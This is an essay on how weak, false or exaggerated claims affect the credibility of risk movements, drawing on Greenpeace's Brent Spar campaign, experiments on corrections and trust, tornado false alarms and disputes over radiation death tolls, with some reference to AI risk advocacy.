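# What Weak or False Arguments Cost the Movements That Use Them: Nuclear, GMO, Vaccine, Climate and AI Risk Campaigns

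## How a movement can lose credibility through its arguments

A risk movement consists of people and groups who campaign to have a danger recognized and reduced. Examples include the climate movement and the movements against nuclear power, genetically modified crops and vaccines. A more recent one is AI risk advocacy, which aims to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. These movements rarely rely on one argument. As they grow, they add supporting claims, often from allies with other concerns, and some of these claims turn out to be weak or false.

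Greenpeace had this experience in 1995, when it campaigned to stop Shell from sinking the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the deep Atlantic. Activists occupied the buoy at the end of April and took samples from its tanks. On 16 June, Greenpeace announced that more than 5,500 tonnes of oil remained on board; Shell's figure was 100 tonnes (Hacke, 2023). Four days later, Shell gave up its plan. Greenpeace apologized in September. According to *Greenpeace's Brent Spar apology* (Schoon, 1995), the activists had lowered containers down the vent pipes and had probably collected oil trapped in the pipes. The British energy minister, Tim Eggar, called the campaign "completely misleading".

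According to Hacke, Greenpeace then lost the trust of supporters and journalists, especially in Britain. The political scientist Grant Jordan judged that Greenpeace had hurt its own image more than Shell's. Yet in 1998 the governments around the North-East Atlantic ratified a ban on dumping steel installations at sea, which was more than Greenpeace had asked of Shell. It is therefore unclear how much the error harmed Greenpeace's cause. Similar questions arise whenever campaigners use bad arguments, including whether they lose credibility, with whom, and for how long.

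Andy Masley, who writes about data centers and works in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), thinks that people who warn about advanced AI have to be careful with simple facts. They already ask their listeners to accept very strange claims, and in his view, if they get simple facts wrong, listeners will take the strange claims for more of the same carelessness. The dumping ban is a reason to doubt that factual errors always have this effect.

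### False, weak, exaggerated and unproven claims

A false argument is a claim that the evidence contradicts, like the 5,500 tonnes. A weak argument is a claim made with more confidence than its evidence justified, even if it later proved true, as when someone forecasts a flood because of a dream and the river then rises. Exaggeration inflates the size, likelihood or speed of something real. The inflated claim is false if the evidence rules it out, and otherwise weak. An unproven claim is one that nobody has yet been able to settle, and making one is acceptable if the speaker presents it as unproven.

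People often confuse unsupported claims with false ones. *Is trust a zero-sum game?* (Dawson, Bista and Wilson, 2025) reports that researchers typically define misinformation as claims that either lack any evidence or are verifiably false. The difference matters to a movement because it can abandon an openly tentative claim without embarrassment, but not one it announced as fact.

Greenpeace presented its Brent Spar figure sometimes with a caveat and sometimes without one. In the apology, which the Oil & Gas Journal printed in part in *Greenpeace* (1995), Greenpeace UK's director Peter Melchett wrote that the group had often described its results as "not definitive". But on 19 June, the day before Shell gave way, he had written to Shell UK's board and stated a particular quantity of oil, based on the same samples, without that caveat.

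A bad argument can also accompany a good conclusion. In *The beached buoy*, the deep-sea biologist Rice (1996) argued that Shell was right about disposal at sea but for the wrong reasons. Two other marine scientists, John Gage and John Gordon, wrote that a report commissioned by Shell underestimated the number of species in the deep sea and ignored undersea storms that might carry pollution upward. Shell's case therefore had defects too, and showing that Greenpeace had the tonnage wrong did not settle what to do with the buoy.

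Debunking means publicly showing that a claim is false or unsupported, while self-correction means publicly withdrawing one's own claim. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice. For example, Greenpeace withdrew its own figure, but only after correspondence with Det Norske Veritas, the Norwegian certification body Shell had hired to survey the buoy, revealed the mistake.

It also matters who made the claim and how much the campaign depended on it. The oil figure was Greenpeace's own, but it was not the main case. By Greenpeace's account, the activists built the campaign on the principle that "The sea is not a dustbin", which applies to 100 tonnes of sludge as well as to 5,500 tonnes of oil. A borrowed argument is a supporting claim that a movement takes from an ally or outside source and that its main case does not depend on. For example, a campaigner on AI could have borrowed a comparison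 from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* between the water needs of a proposed data center in Chile and those of a nearby town. Undark (2025) reported that Hao later acknowledged an error in units that had apparently inflated the figure about a thousandfold.

A group that borrows a number from someone else usually hasn't seen how it was calculated, so it is badly placed to check it. The group can't retract the number on the author's behalf, but it can stop using it without admitting a mistake of its own. A group can also be tied to a claim less directly, by leaving it uncorrected when an ally repeats it or, more weakly still, by only marching beside people who believe it. Masley knows of no AI safety group that promotes the false water statistics, which would leave AI risk advocates mostly with these weaker ties.

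### Three routes to a loss of trust

A bad argument damages a movement's credibility when it leaves an audience less willing to believe or work with the movement than it would otherwise have been. This can happen in three ways.

Most directly, a weak or false argument can make the audience trust the speaker less. Most people cannot assess a claim about low-dose radiation or the behavior of future AI systems, so they judge the person making it, partly by whether that person has been right about things that could be checked. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, the sociologists Benford and Snow (2000) list the speaker's standing as one of three things that make a movement's message credible, along with consistency, both among its claims and between its words and deeds, and a fit with events that people can point to. Experiments broadly support this. Participants in Dawson and colleagues'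 studies lost trust in a source that made a serious error, whatever kind of source it was. A claim may reduce trust even if nobody debunks it. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, people rated a source as less reliable merely because its claim was unexpected, which is a problem for anyone trying to warn of an unfamiliar danger.

A weak or false argument can also make the audience doubt the speaker's other claims. One reason is distrust of the speaker. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* found that news of a scientist's past misconduct damaged belief in a claim as much as an attack on its evidence did. People may also come to doubt the idea itself, which hurts later speakers who did nothing wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014), calls this an inoculation effect.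 He says that people who see a terrible argument for an idea defeated are more likely to doubt the idea later, even when they hear much better arguments. A related possibility is that weak arguments make the strong ones presented with them less persuasive. Obermaier and Koch, in *The paradox of argument strength*, found this in later experiments after their first had found the reverse, and *When Less is More* reports a similar effect that failed to replicate.

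The last way a movement can lose credibility is through its allies. Alexander explains that people think about a group through its central examples, and that opponents can change which examples those are. Someone who thinks first of the Westboro Baptist Church, a tiny congregation known for picketing funerals, will hear every other religious speaker differently, and those speakers will spend their time explaining that they don't do the same. Alexander concludes that if outsiders will judge the whole group by its worst members anyway, the better members have a reason to defend them.

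Allies can also make one another look good. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested whether an extreme group makes a moderate one look worse by association or more reasonable by contrast. Both experiments found the contrast effect. However, they varied tactics and agendas, not the truth of a claim. Participants also read about the two groups one right after the other, which the researchers note favors contrast. It is therefore still unclear whether a careful group gains or loses when an ally uses a false statistic.

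Spillover is the loss of trust that passes from one claim to another, or from one group to its allies. It does not always happen: *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* found that misinformation on a page of search results did not lower people's trust in the accurate results around it. Spillover can also extend beyond allies, and in several of Dawson and colleagues' comparisons, an error by one source reduced trust in all the sources, including competitors.

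### Four audiences

Benford and Snow describe movements as making their case to constituents, antagonists and bystanders. Experts and officials form a separate audience here because they can check a claim and act on it in ways that ordinary bystanders cannot. The four audiences are therefore the general public, opponents, experts and officials, and the movement's own members.

The general public gives a campaign little attention and may never hear that a claim was corrected. Public reactions can also differ between countries. The boycott of Shell spread across continental Europe, but the loss of faith in Greenpeace that Hacke describes was specific to Britain.

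A movement's opponents hardly trust it to begin with, but they can use a debunked claim against it with people who are still undecided. Within days of Greenpeace's apology, *Greenpeace and spar oil*, an editorial in the trade publication Oil & Gas Journal, mocked the group's "crackerjack researchers."

Experts and officials are fewer, and movements need them for years. Some of them can separate the quality of an argument from the merits of the cause. Marine scientists, for example, kept criticizing Shell's case while Greenpeace was apologizing for its own. Officials have often already taken a side. Eggar's government had approved the dumping, so he was hardly a neutral judge of who had misled whom.

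Campaigners most easily forget how their arguments affect their own members. The Independent's editorial *Better to blunder than to lie* gave Greenpeace credit for admitting its mistake, but reasoned that its supporters were tired of manipulation by governments and companies and would soon leave a group that behaved the same way. Masley worries that lazy arguments attract people who think lazily about AI, which makes the movement's judgment worse even if no one leaves. Exaggeration can also discourage existing members. Benford found that activists in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s who stressed how severe and urgent the threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it.

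### Why the cost is hard to measure

Credibility cost can't be observed directly, because it depends on how much people would have trusted a movement if it had never used a certain argument. Suppose 35 percent of an audience trusts the movement, but 40 percent would have trusted it without the argument. The cost is five points, even if trust has risen from 30 percent the year before. A poll can measure only the 35 percent. Jordan's verdict on Greenpeace's image, like every verdict of its kind, is an informed judgment about what trust would have been otherwise.

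Comparing trust before and after a debunking does not solve the problem, because opinion also changes for other reasons. An accident or an election may shift it, and Dawson and colleagues note that trust in public institutions has been falling since at least the 1970s. Causation can also run the other way. Simpson and colleagues point out that a faction may turn to radical tactics because it is already losing attention to a more moderate one. A faction might make wild claims for the same reason, and an observer would then blame the claims for the decline that led to them.

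Another problem with surveys is that the reasons people give may not be their real ones. The LessWrong post *the american people really hate data centers* argues that answering people's stated complaints about data centers wins over only a few percent of them, because those complaints were never the true objection. If that is right, support for a cause can survive the debunking of a claim because it never depended on that claim. An analyst who sees steady support might wrongly conclude that the audience had forgiven the error.

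Famous cases probably overstate how much a weak or false argument usually affects a movement, in either direction. People remember the Brent Spar because activists boarded it at sea and a large company backed down, but few people write about a dubious statistic that a campaign used for a year and quietly dropped. Benford and Snow note that researchers rarely study failed attempts at persuasion. Experiments can supply the missing comparison by randomly assigning who sees the error, but reading about an organization for a few minutes is a poor substitute for living with a movement for years.

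### What a bad argument can bring in

The harm a bad argument does to a movement has to be weighed against what the movement gains from it. Bad arguments can bring attention, members, allies and laws, so campaigners who use them are not always being foolish. Benford and Snow report a hypothesis that a message covering more problems can mobilize more groups, as long as people can plausibly connect the problems. West German activists who campaigned against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in the late 1980s linked their cause with those of the peace, ecology, women's, neighborhood and labor movements. But broadening a message can also lead activists to quarrel over ideological purity and turf, and in the nineteenth-century American labor movement, members stretched the message into a form their leaders disliked.

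Claims about what a movement gained from a bad argument need as much skepticism as claims about what it lost. Greenpeace published its oil figure only four days before Shell retreated, some seven weeks into the campaign, when the boycott was already under way. Greenpeace quite possibly would have won the dumping ban without the figure, in which case the error gained it very little. Message testing, which uses surveys or experiments to measure which arguments move an audience most, can estimate the immediate gain from an argument but not the loss if the argument is later discredited.

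A bad argument may also help pass the wrong law. Masley fears that politicians who back a moratorium on building new data centers will take credit for acting on AI and leave the most dangerous models unregulated. Opponents of data centers who care mainly about water or electricity bills would still consider the moratorium a success.

### Questions for each case

The older movements and the AI episodes differ in nearly everything except their shape, so it helps to ask the same things of each:

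- What did people claim, with how much confidence, and what did the evidence at the time support?
- Who took the claim up, and did they make it part of their main case or use it as an extra?
- How did the debunking come about, who did it, and how long did it take?
- What did the movement do then? It might have corrected itself, gone quiet, or carried on repeating the claim.
- What happened to trust, in each of the four audiences, and what happened to policy?

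## Experiments on debunked claims and trust

Most of the experiments relevant to a movement's credibility concern politicians, scientists or health authorities rather than campaigners. Some researchers asked whether people still believed the source, and others asked whether people would still vote for it. It helps to work out how much trust a listener should lose over one false claim before looking at what people did.

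### How much one false claim should matter

Suppose a listener thinks that a source is either careful, in which case 95 percent of its claims are true, or careless, in which case 60 percent are. The listener is 80 percent sure that the source is careful. The chance that its next claim is true is then

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88.

Someone now debunks one of the source's claims. Only 5 percent of a careful source's claims are false, against 40 percent of a careless one's, so the listener should become more suspicious. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the source is careful:

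(0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.04 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 0.33.

The expected accuracy of the next claim falls from 88 percent to about 72 percent. For a skeptic who starts out only 20 percent sure that the source is careful, it falls from 67 percent to about 61 percent. The skeptic loses less trust because they already expected mistakes.

| Confidence that the source is careful, before | Confidence after one debunked claim | Expected accuracy of the next claim, before | Expected accuracy, after |
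|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 67.0% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 11% | 77.5% | 63.9% |
| 80% | 33% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| 99% | 93% | 94.7% | 92.4% |

Simple updating therefore predicts that friends will lose more trust than skeptics, unless they are very committed. Someone who is 99 percent sure that the source is careful will treat the error as a fluke and lose only about two points. With these numbers, a listener who starts out about 74 percent sure loses the most, which suggests that a movement risks losing the most trust among people who like it but haven't fully made up their minds.

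By the same arithmetic, trust returns slowly. One false claim divides the odds that the source is careful by eight, while one true claim multiplies them by only about 1.6. The listener would have to see five claims confirmed to make up for one false one, and few people follow a campaign that closely.

Real listeners may not behave like this, because they may distrust the debunker or may never have expected much accuracy from the source. Both happen when the source is a politician.

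### Fact-checks of politicians

In *Processing political misinformation* (2017), Swire, Berinsky and colleagues showed 1,776 Americans four true and four false statements by Donald Trump, including his false claim that vaccines cause autism. They ran the experiment in November 2015, when Trump was one of 14 candidates for the Republican presidential nomination. Some participants saw his name on the statements and others did not. All of them first rated their belief in each statement from 0 to 10. They then read short fact-checks of the statements, which cited nonpartisan sources, and rated their belief again either immediately or a week later.

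Trump's supporters and other participants believed his false statements less after reading the fact-checks, though part of the old belief returned within a week. His supporters' feelings toward him and their intention to vote for him hardly changed, and the small changes were no different when the statements were attributed to him. Supporters who changed their minds most about the facts were no more likely than the rest to turn against him. In a second experiment, with 960 people in July 2016, it made little difference whether the researchers presented the same kind of correction as coming from Democrats, Republicans or a nonpartisan website.

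One result suggested that the errors affected belief in Trump's other claims. After a week, even Republicans believed his true statements less if they had seen his name on them. People also believed his false statements more if they had seen his name. Perhaps they remembered that he had been wrong about some things but forgot which. This is weak evidence, because every participant read fact-checks and there was no comparison group.

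Corrections generally work, according to *Would I lie to you?*, a British study of political misinformation, but people who have seen a false claim and its correction usually still believe the claim more than if they had never seen it. They often rely on it even more when researchers test them indirectly, by asking them to draw inferences. This could tempt campaigners, since a false argument can keep some of its persuasive effect after it is debunked.

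Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, ran a similar test closer to the 2016 election, with one sample of 1,203 people and another of 2,983. Trump's convention speech had suggested that crime was rising sharply, although FBI figures showed a long decline. Some participants read a news article that summarized the speech, and others read the same article with the FBI figures added. Some also read a statement in which Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejected the figures. In the smaller sample, Trump supporters who did not see the figures rated the change in crime at 4.17 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant the largest increase. Those who read the fact-check rated it at 3.31, and the average rose to only 3.62 among those who also read Manafort's denial.

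The fact-check had no statistically significant effect on how favorably people saw Trump, but it may have had a small one. In the larger sample, supporters who read the fact-check rated him 0.21 points lower on a five-point scale than supporters who read only his claims. The standard error was 0.13, so a loss of 0.4 points would fit the data about as well as no loss. Trump's supporters accepted the correction, but they thought the article was less fair when it contained the fact-check, and in the smaller sample they also thought federal crime statistics were less accurate.

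The same researchers recruited people to watch the first presidential debate and surveyed them as soon as it ended. A random half read a correction saying that unemployment had fallen in Michigan and Ohio, contrary to what Trump had implied. The correction made their beliefs more accurate, whichever candidate they supported. Five days later, it had no measurable effect on how much the 527 people in the final analysis liked Trump or whether they planned to vote for him. Trump supporters who had read it were somewhat less likely than his other supporters to say that he had won the debate.

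Participants in the study by Swire and colleagues accepted that a politician had said false things but liked him no less, possibly because they had seen as many true statements as false ones. *Does truth matter to voters?* (Aird, Ecker and colleagues, 2018) tested this explanation on 370 Australians. Each participant saw statements by one of the two main party leaders, Bill Shorten or Malcolm Turnbull. Half saw four false statements and four true ones, and the other half saw four false and one true. Support, a combined measure of voting intention, feelings and perceived accuracy, did not change significantly in the balanced group but fell in the group that saw mostly false statements. In that group, average feelings toward the politician dropped from 0.48 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

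Americans reacted much less. *They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar* (Swire-Thompson, Ecker and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with 1,500 participants, using statements by Trump and by Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator. Here too, feelings toward the politicians worsened only when false statements heavily outnumbered true ones, and the researchers called the effect "extremely small". Aird and colleagues report it as a fall from 0.45 to 0.43 on the same scale. The pattern was the same on the left and the right. In Northeastern University's *Learning that Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump lied doesn't change supporters' opinions*, Briony Swire-Thompson suggested that this is because people have little faith in politicians to begin with, so there isn't much room for it to fall.

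Different numbers in the updating example produce a similar pattern. Suppose a voter thinks that a politician's statements are true either 60 percent of the time or 40 percent of the time, and is 80 percent sure of the higher figure. Four true and four false statements are equally likely either way, so the voter learns nothing from them. One true and four false statements lower the voter's confidence in the higher figure from 80 to 54 percent, but the expected accuracy of the next statement falls only from 56 to 51 percent. Voters who barely punish a politician for lying may therefore be updating sensibly from low expectations, or they may care more about other things. These experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, though the gap between Australians and Americans shows that the answer depends on the setting.

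The experiments also don't clearly confirm that supporters lose more trust than opponents. Among the Australians, support fell whether or not the politician came from the participant's preferred party. In the first Trump experiment, participants' feelings toward him were related to their change in belief only among Democrats one week after the fact-checks (a correlation of 0.36). The debate study fits the prediction better, since only Trump's supporters changed their view of who had won, but hardly any Clinton supporters had thought he won in the first place.

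### Admitting doubts and disclosing bad news

*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) compared how people judge scientists who admit an error, keep quiet about it or insist that they were right. In the first study, 337 German speakers read an invented interview with a psychologist, who said either that he now doubted the findings of one of his old studies or that the study had no weaknesses. He also said whether he would adopt reforms such as sharing his data openly. Participants thought the psychologist was more honest and well-meaning if he expressed doubt, and no less competent. His doubts did not affect how credible his future research seemed.

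This comparison can't show whether expressing doubt raised trust or claiming certainty lowered it, so the researchers added a neutral version of the interview to their second study, which had 365 participants. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants rated the credibility of the researcher's future work at 4.28 if he expressed doubts, 4.24 if the interview didn't mention doubt and 3.63 if he insisted that he had none. Ratings of his expertise followed the same pattern. Claiming certainty reduced trust in him, while admitting doubt made no measurable difference compared with saying nothing.

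Promising to do better did help. A researcher who planned to adopt the reforms scored 4.31 for credibility, against 3.76 for one who was undecided and 3.46 for one who refused. In the first study, it didn't matter whether he promised to apply some or many of the reforms. If this carries over to campaigners, a group that has made a mistake gains more from saying how it will check its claims in future than from apologizing.

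A real retraction would probably draw a harsher reaction. The invented psychologist volunteered his doubts in a friendly interview, without having been caught. His study was about group sizes, and little depended on it. Altenmüller and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which readers found a science blogger more honest but less expert after the blogger admitted overgeneralizing a result. They suggest that their own researcher avoided this penalty because he said his knowledge of methods had improved, whereas the blogger's mistake may have looked careless. Greenpeace's tonnage figure was closer to the blogger's mistake, and the campaign had relied on it far more heavily. The participants in the second study were also mostly students, and nine in ten had attended university or were still there.

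A source can also volunteer facts that hurt its case. Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested this in 2021 on more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans, in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, as Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* explains. People who were openly told bad news about a vaccine were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to be vaccinated. A movement that mentions the weak points in its evidence may similarly persuade fewer people today but keep more of their trust for the next warning. The experiments measured both effects at once, so they don't show whether the extra trust lasts long enough to be useful.

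Admitting uncertainty in general seems to have little effect on trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments in which some people learned how uncertain a piece of evidence was and others did not. There was no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the 28 experiments found none individually. A campaigner who says "we don't know how likely this is" should therefore expect to be trusted about as much as one who doesn't. This removes one common excuse for overstating a claim, though the vaccine experiments show that candor can make a message less persuasive even when trust in the messenger doesn't fall.

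Researchers have also planned a much larger test, a megastudy, which compares many messages at once against the same control group. According to its *Preregistration* (2026), it will test 20 ways of raising Americans' trust in climate scientists, which the organizers and their advisers chose from more than a hundred proposals. In one message, printed in full in the study's *Questionnaire*, the climate scientist Douglas Maraun says that climate models underestimated how fast European summers were warming, and describes how researchers improved the models. Because this is a real admission of error from a field with determined opponents, it is a harder test than one that uses an invented psychologist. For the five messages that work best, the researchers will survey people again after a week. They had collected no data when they registered the study in April 2026, and they don't appear to have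 published results since.

### Adding weak arguments to strong ones

A weak argument may harm a movement even if nobody debunks it, depending partly on how closely people are listening. In one experiment in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Petty and Cacioppo gave students three strong arguments for a proposal, three weak ones, or all six. Students who did not expect the proposal to affect them agreed with it most when they read all six. They seem to have taken the number of arguments as a sign that the proposal had merit. Students who did expect it to affect them agreed no more after reading all six than after reading only the three strong ones. In a further experiment, students read either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. The number of arguments mattered more to students with little at stake, and the quality mattered more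 to students with a lot at stake.

The weak arguments in the mixed message neither helped nor hurt its case with attentive readers. But Friedrich and colleagues reported in *Argument Integration and Attitude Change* (1996) that weak arguments can make the strong ones beside them less persuasive. One explanation is that people average the arguments they hear instead of adding them up. Suppose a listener would give one argument 8 out of 10 and another 3. If the listener adds the scores, the second argument raises the total from 8 to 11. If the listener averages them, it lowers the result to 5.5, and the campaigner would have done better to leave it out. The other experiments on dilution mentioned earlier gave mixed results.

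If the pattern holds, a long list of arguments suits a leaflet that people will only glance at but is a poor choice for a briefing to officials or scientists. However, officials can read the leaflet too, so a movement can't easily keep the two audiences separate.

These experiments are also limited because they used arguments that readers could recognize as weak. Many of the bad arguments that movements use rest on poor evidence but sound excellent. A figure that is a thousand times too large is more alarming than the correct one, and a reader who doesn't know about the mistake will find it convincing. Dilution explains why a movement might drop an argument that its audience finds unpersuasive, but the experiments on corrections are a better guide to the effects of an impressive statistic that is later debunked.

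### False alarms

People can check a tornado warning within the hour, which they can rarely do with a movement's main warning. In many American tornado warnings, no tornado follows. The share of these false alarms varies across the United States, so Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates. They adjusted statistically for other factors that affect how deadly a tornado is.

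Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, probably because people who had heard more false warnings were slower to take shelter. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. This evidence is stronger than a survey answer in that it concerns what people did when their lives were in danger. However, nobody assigned false alarms to places at random, so the areas may differ in ways that the adjustments missed.

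A forecaster who warns more readily will catch more tornadoes but also raise more false alarms. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the two effects on casualties were about equal, so the weather service could not have saved lives by becoming either quicker or slower to warn. The tornado figures also show that each false alarm makes the next warning less effective. People who warn of rarer disasters often overlook this effect when they argue that a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed catastrophe.

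A false alarm, however, is different from a bad argument. A forecaster who issues a tornado warning on good evidence has made no mistake, even if the storm passes harmlessly, but people still stop responding. A movement might therefore lose credibility over a warning that the evidence fully justified because the disaster did not come, and an observer could easily blame the loss on careless arguments.

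### From politicians and scientists to movements

The experiments on politicians probably understate what a movement would lose. A voter who learns that Trump was wrong about crime still has to choose between him and his opponent, and may still prefer his policies. Someone with little interest in nuclear power or GMOs can just stop listening. Voters also expect politicians to say false things, whereas a group that claims to speak for the evidence has asked people to expect better. Such a group is more like the source in the first updating example, which lost 16 points after one error. Dawson and colleagues asked about trust directly rather than about votes, and found that people did lose trust in a source after a serious error.

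A movement's committed members, by contrast, resemble a politician's supporters. They have many reasons to stay that don't depend on any one statistic, so the results of the Trump experiments may apply fairly well to them. They may accept the correction, stay in the movement and resent the person who corrected the claim.

The effect of a false claim also depends on what else people have heard from the same source. The Australians turned against a politician when four of the five statements they saw were false. A bystander may know only one of a campaign's claims, and if that claim made the news for being wrong, everything the bystander has heard from the campaign is false. Hundreds of accurate pages that the bystander never saw would make no difference. A movement whose true claims are familiar has more protection, much as the balanced fact-checks protected the politicians.

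In other respects, the experiments probably overstate the loss. Aird and colleagues made participants spend at least seven seconds on each fact-check, while many people outside a laboratory never see a correction. The politician experiments followed people for a week at most, so they provide almost no evidence on whether a movement recovers in a year or in ten.

People's stated attitudes can also change without their behavior changing. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) identified several messages that persuaded Americans, but none of them increased donations to environmental causes. A debunking might likewise lower trust by a few points without reducing the number of donors or marchers. That isn't a safe assumption, though, because in the tornado study the loss showed up in behavior.

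Campaigners who admit doubt or error would probably fare worse than the scientists in these experiments. A researcher who doubts an old finding looks conscientious, partly because people think scientists are supposed to do this. A campaigner wants something from the audience, and opponents will repeat the admission for as long as it is useful to them, as the oil industry's trade press did with Greenpeace's apology. The penalty for denying all doubt is the result most likely to apply to campaigners too, since there is no obvious reason an audience would forgive overconfidence more readily in an activist than in a professor.

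The prediction about friends and skeptics is still unsettled, and real movements offer a better test of it than laboratory experiments have so far. Pollsters and researchers sometimes recorded who changed their minds after a scandal, including who lost trust in climate scientists after the 2009 leak of their emails. If simple updating is right, people who were fairly sympathetic beforehand should have changed their minds the most. If the loss of trust was mainly among people who already distrusted the movement, they were probably using the scandal to confirm what they already thought.

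## The anti-nuclear movement and radiation death tolls

Anti-nuclear campaigners have opposed weapons tests since the 1950s and power stations since the 1960s, often citing estimates of how many people radiation has killed. Two of the largest estimates are that fallout from bomb tests killed 400,000 American infants and that the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine killed 985,000 people. Some of the best-known criticism of both estimates came from people who had belonged to the movement or later joined it.

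### Sternglass's estimate of infant deaths

In 1969, Ernest Sternglass, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, estimated that fallout had killed about 400,000 American babies between 1950 and 1965. He thought that strontium-90, a radioactive substance in the fallout, had weakened their resistance to disease. He reached a large audience through an *Esquire* article, "The Death of All Children", in which he argued that if the United States ever used a proposed antiballistic missile system, the fallout would kill every child in the country.

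Sternglass assumed that infant mortality would have kept falling at the same percentage rate as it did between 1935 and 1950, and he blamed fallout for the deaths above that curve (Körblein, 2023, *Statistical modeling of trends in infant mortality after atmospheric nuclear weapons testing*). Official statistics allow a rough version of his calculation. About 56 of every 1,000 American babies died in their first year in 1935, and about 29 in 1950. At that pace, the rate would have reached about 15 by 1965, but it was actually nearly 25. With almost 3.8 million births, the gap amounts to more than 35,000 deaths in 1965 alone.

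Sternglass's projected curve for infant mortality keeps falling toward zero. By 2018, it would have reached about 1.5 deaths per 1,000 births, while the real figure was still between 5 and 6. Under his method, fallout would therefore account for most infant deaths that year, more than fifty years after the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The decline may have slowed in the 1950s because antibiotics had already prevented the deaths that were easiest to prevent. Sternglass needed good evidence that more babies died where and when more fallout landed, but critics quoted by Körblein found no "direct relationship" between the fallout and the changes in the trend.

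Sternglass had also misread the work of Alice Stewart, an epidemiologist at Oxford. She had found that X-raying pregnant women roughly doubled a child's chance of dying of cancer. He took her to have shown that it doubled infant mortality, which would mean far more deaths, because very few infants die of cancer. Stewart corrected him in the *New Scientist* in July 1969, although he supported her work. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had argued for missile defense, wrote that the evidence did not prove Sternglass right, but that scientists knew too little about fallout to dismiss his numbers as fantastic.

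### Tamplin's lower figure and the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed American nuclear weapons and promoted and regulated nuclear power, sent Sternglass's paper to its laboratories for comment. John Gofman, a physician and nuclear chemist, had founded the biomedical division at the Livermore laboratory in California. He passed the paper to his colleague Arthur Tamplin, who calculated that fallout had killed at most about 4,000 infants, a hundredth of Sternglass's figure.

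Gofman expected the commission to be delighted. But in the Department of Energy's *Oral History of Dr. John W. Gofman, M.D., Ph.D.* (1995), he recalled that two officials wanted Tamplin to publish in "some more restricted genetics journal" instead of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which the public could read. According to The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, a sympathetic obituary, officials asked for a critique of Sternglass that gave no estimate at all. Gofman accused them of wanting a whitewash, and Tamplin published his estimate of 4,000 in the *Bulletin*. Later that year, Tamplin sought approval for a talk on the hazards of nuclear power. By Gofman's account, a Livermore manager crossed out nearly everything except "the prepositions and conjunctions" and told Tamplin he could give the original only as a private citizen, at his own expense.

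John Totter, one of the two officials, remembered the pair differently. In his own interview for the Department of Energy, he said they had let "local politics" into their science and attacked radiation standards without understanding how experts set them. He kept their photographs on his wall to remind himself whom he couldn't trust.

By then Gofman and Tamplin had produced an alarming number of their own. At an engineering conference in October 1969, Gofman asked what would happen if every American received the full dose that federal rules allowed the population, 0.17 rem a year (the rem is a unit of radiation dose). The toxicologist Calabrese (2023) sets out their calculation in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*. Over 30 years, the allowed dose adds up to about 5 rem. Gofman and Tamplin assumed that each rem raises the cancer rate by 1 percent, so 5 rem would raise it by 5 percent.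 About 280 of every 100,000 people developed cancer each year, so a 5 percent increase meant 14 more cases per 100,000, or 14,000 a year among the roughly 100 million Americans over 30. They added 2,000 for the greater sensitivity of children, and soon doubled the total to 32,000 by assuming that radiation was twice as dangerous.

This estimate had weaknesses too. Calabrese notes that the 2,000 had no numerical justification, and that about a decade later expert committees put the risk per rem roughly ten times lower. The estimate was also based on the exposure the rules permitted, while real power plants released much less. Gofman recalled the commission insisting that it would never expose people to even one millirad a year, though it allowed 170. At one millirad, the same formula gives about 190 cancers a year instead of 32,000. Gofman reasonably replied that the commission could then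 easily cut the limit tenfold, as he and Tamplin proposed, but it refused.

Gofman and Tamplin were more credible critics than Sternglass partly because they had worked for the AEC and had just cut an anti-nuclear estimate by 99 percent. The commission then treated them in a way that made it look as if it had something to hide. Gofman told Mother Earth News that their work gave people who already doubted nuclear power "some concrete evidence", though he declined the title of father of the antinuclear movement. In 1974, he testified for Sam Lovejoy, a farmer who had toppled a weather tower at the site of a planned nuclear plant in Massachusetts. Common Dreams (2007) calls Lovejoy's acquittal a monumental moment for the movement, although the court acquitted him because of a technical flaw in the charge, not because of Gofman's evidence.

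Their dispute with the commission also affected policy. According to Calabrese, Gofman's testimony to the Senate led the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on low-dose radiation. The committee recommended the linear no-threshold rule, under which any dose, however small, adds cancer risk in proportion to its size. The Environmental Protection Agency adopted the rule and later extended it to chemicals. Calabrese has long opposed the rule, so he has a reason to stress its origins in a flawed calculation. However, an Academy panel reviewed the evidence again in 2005 and found no safe threshold.

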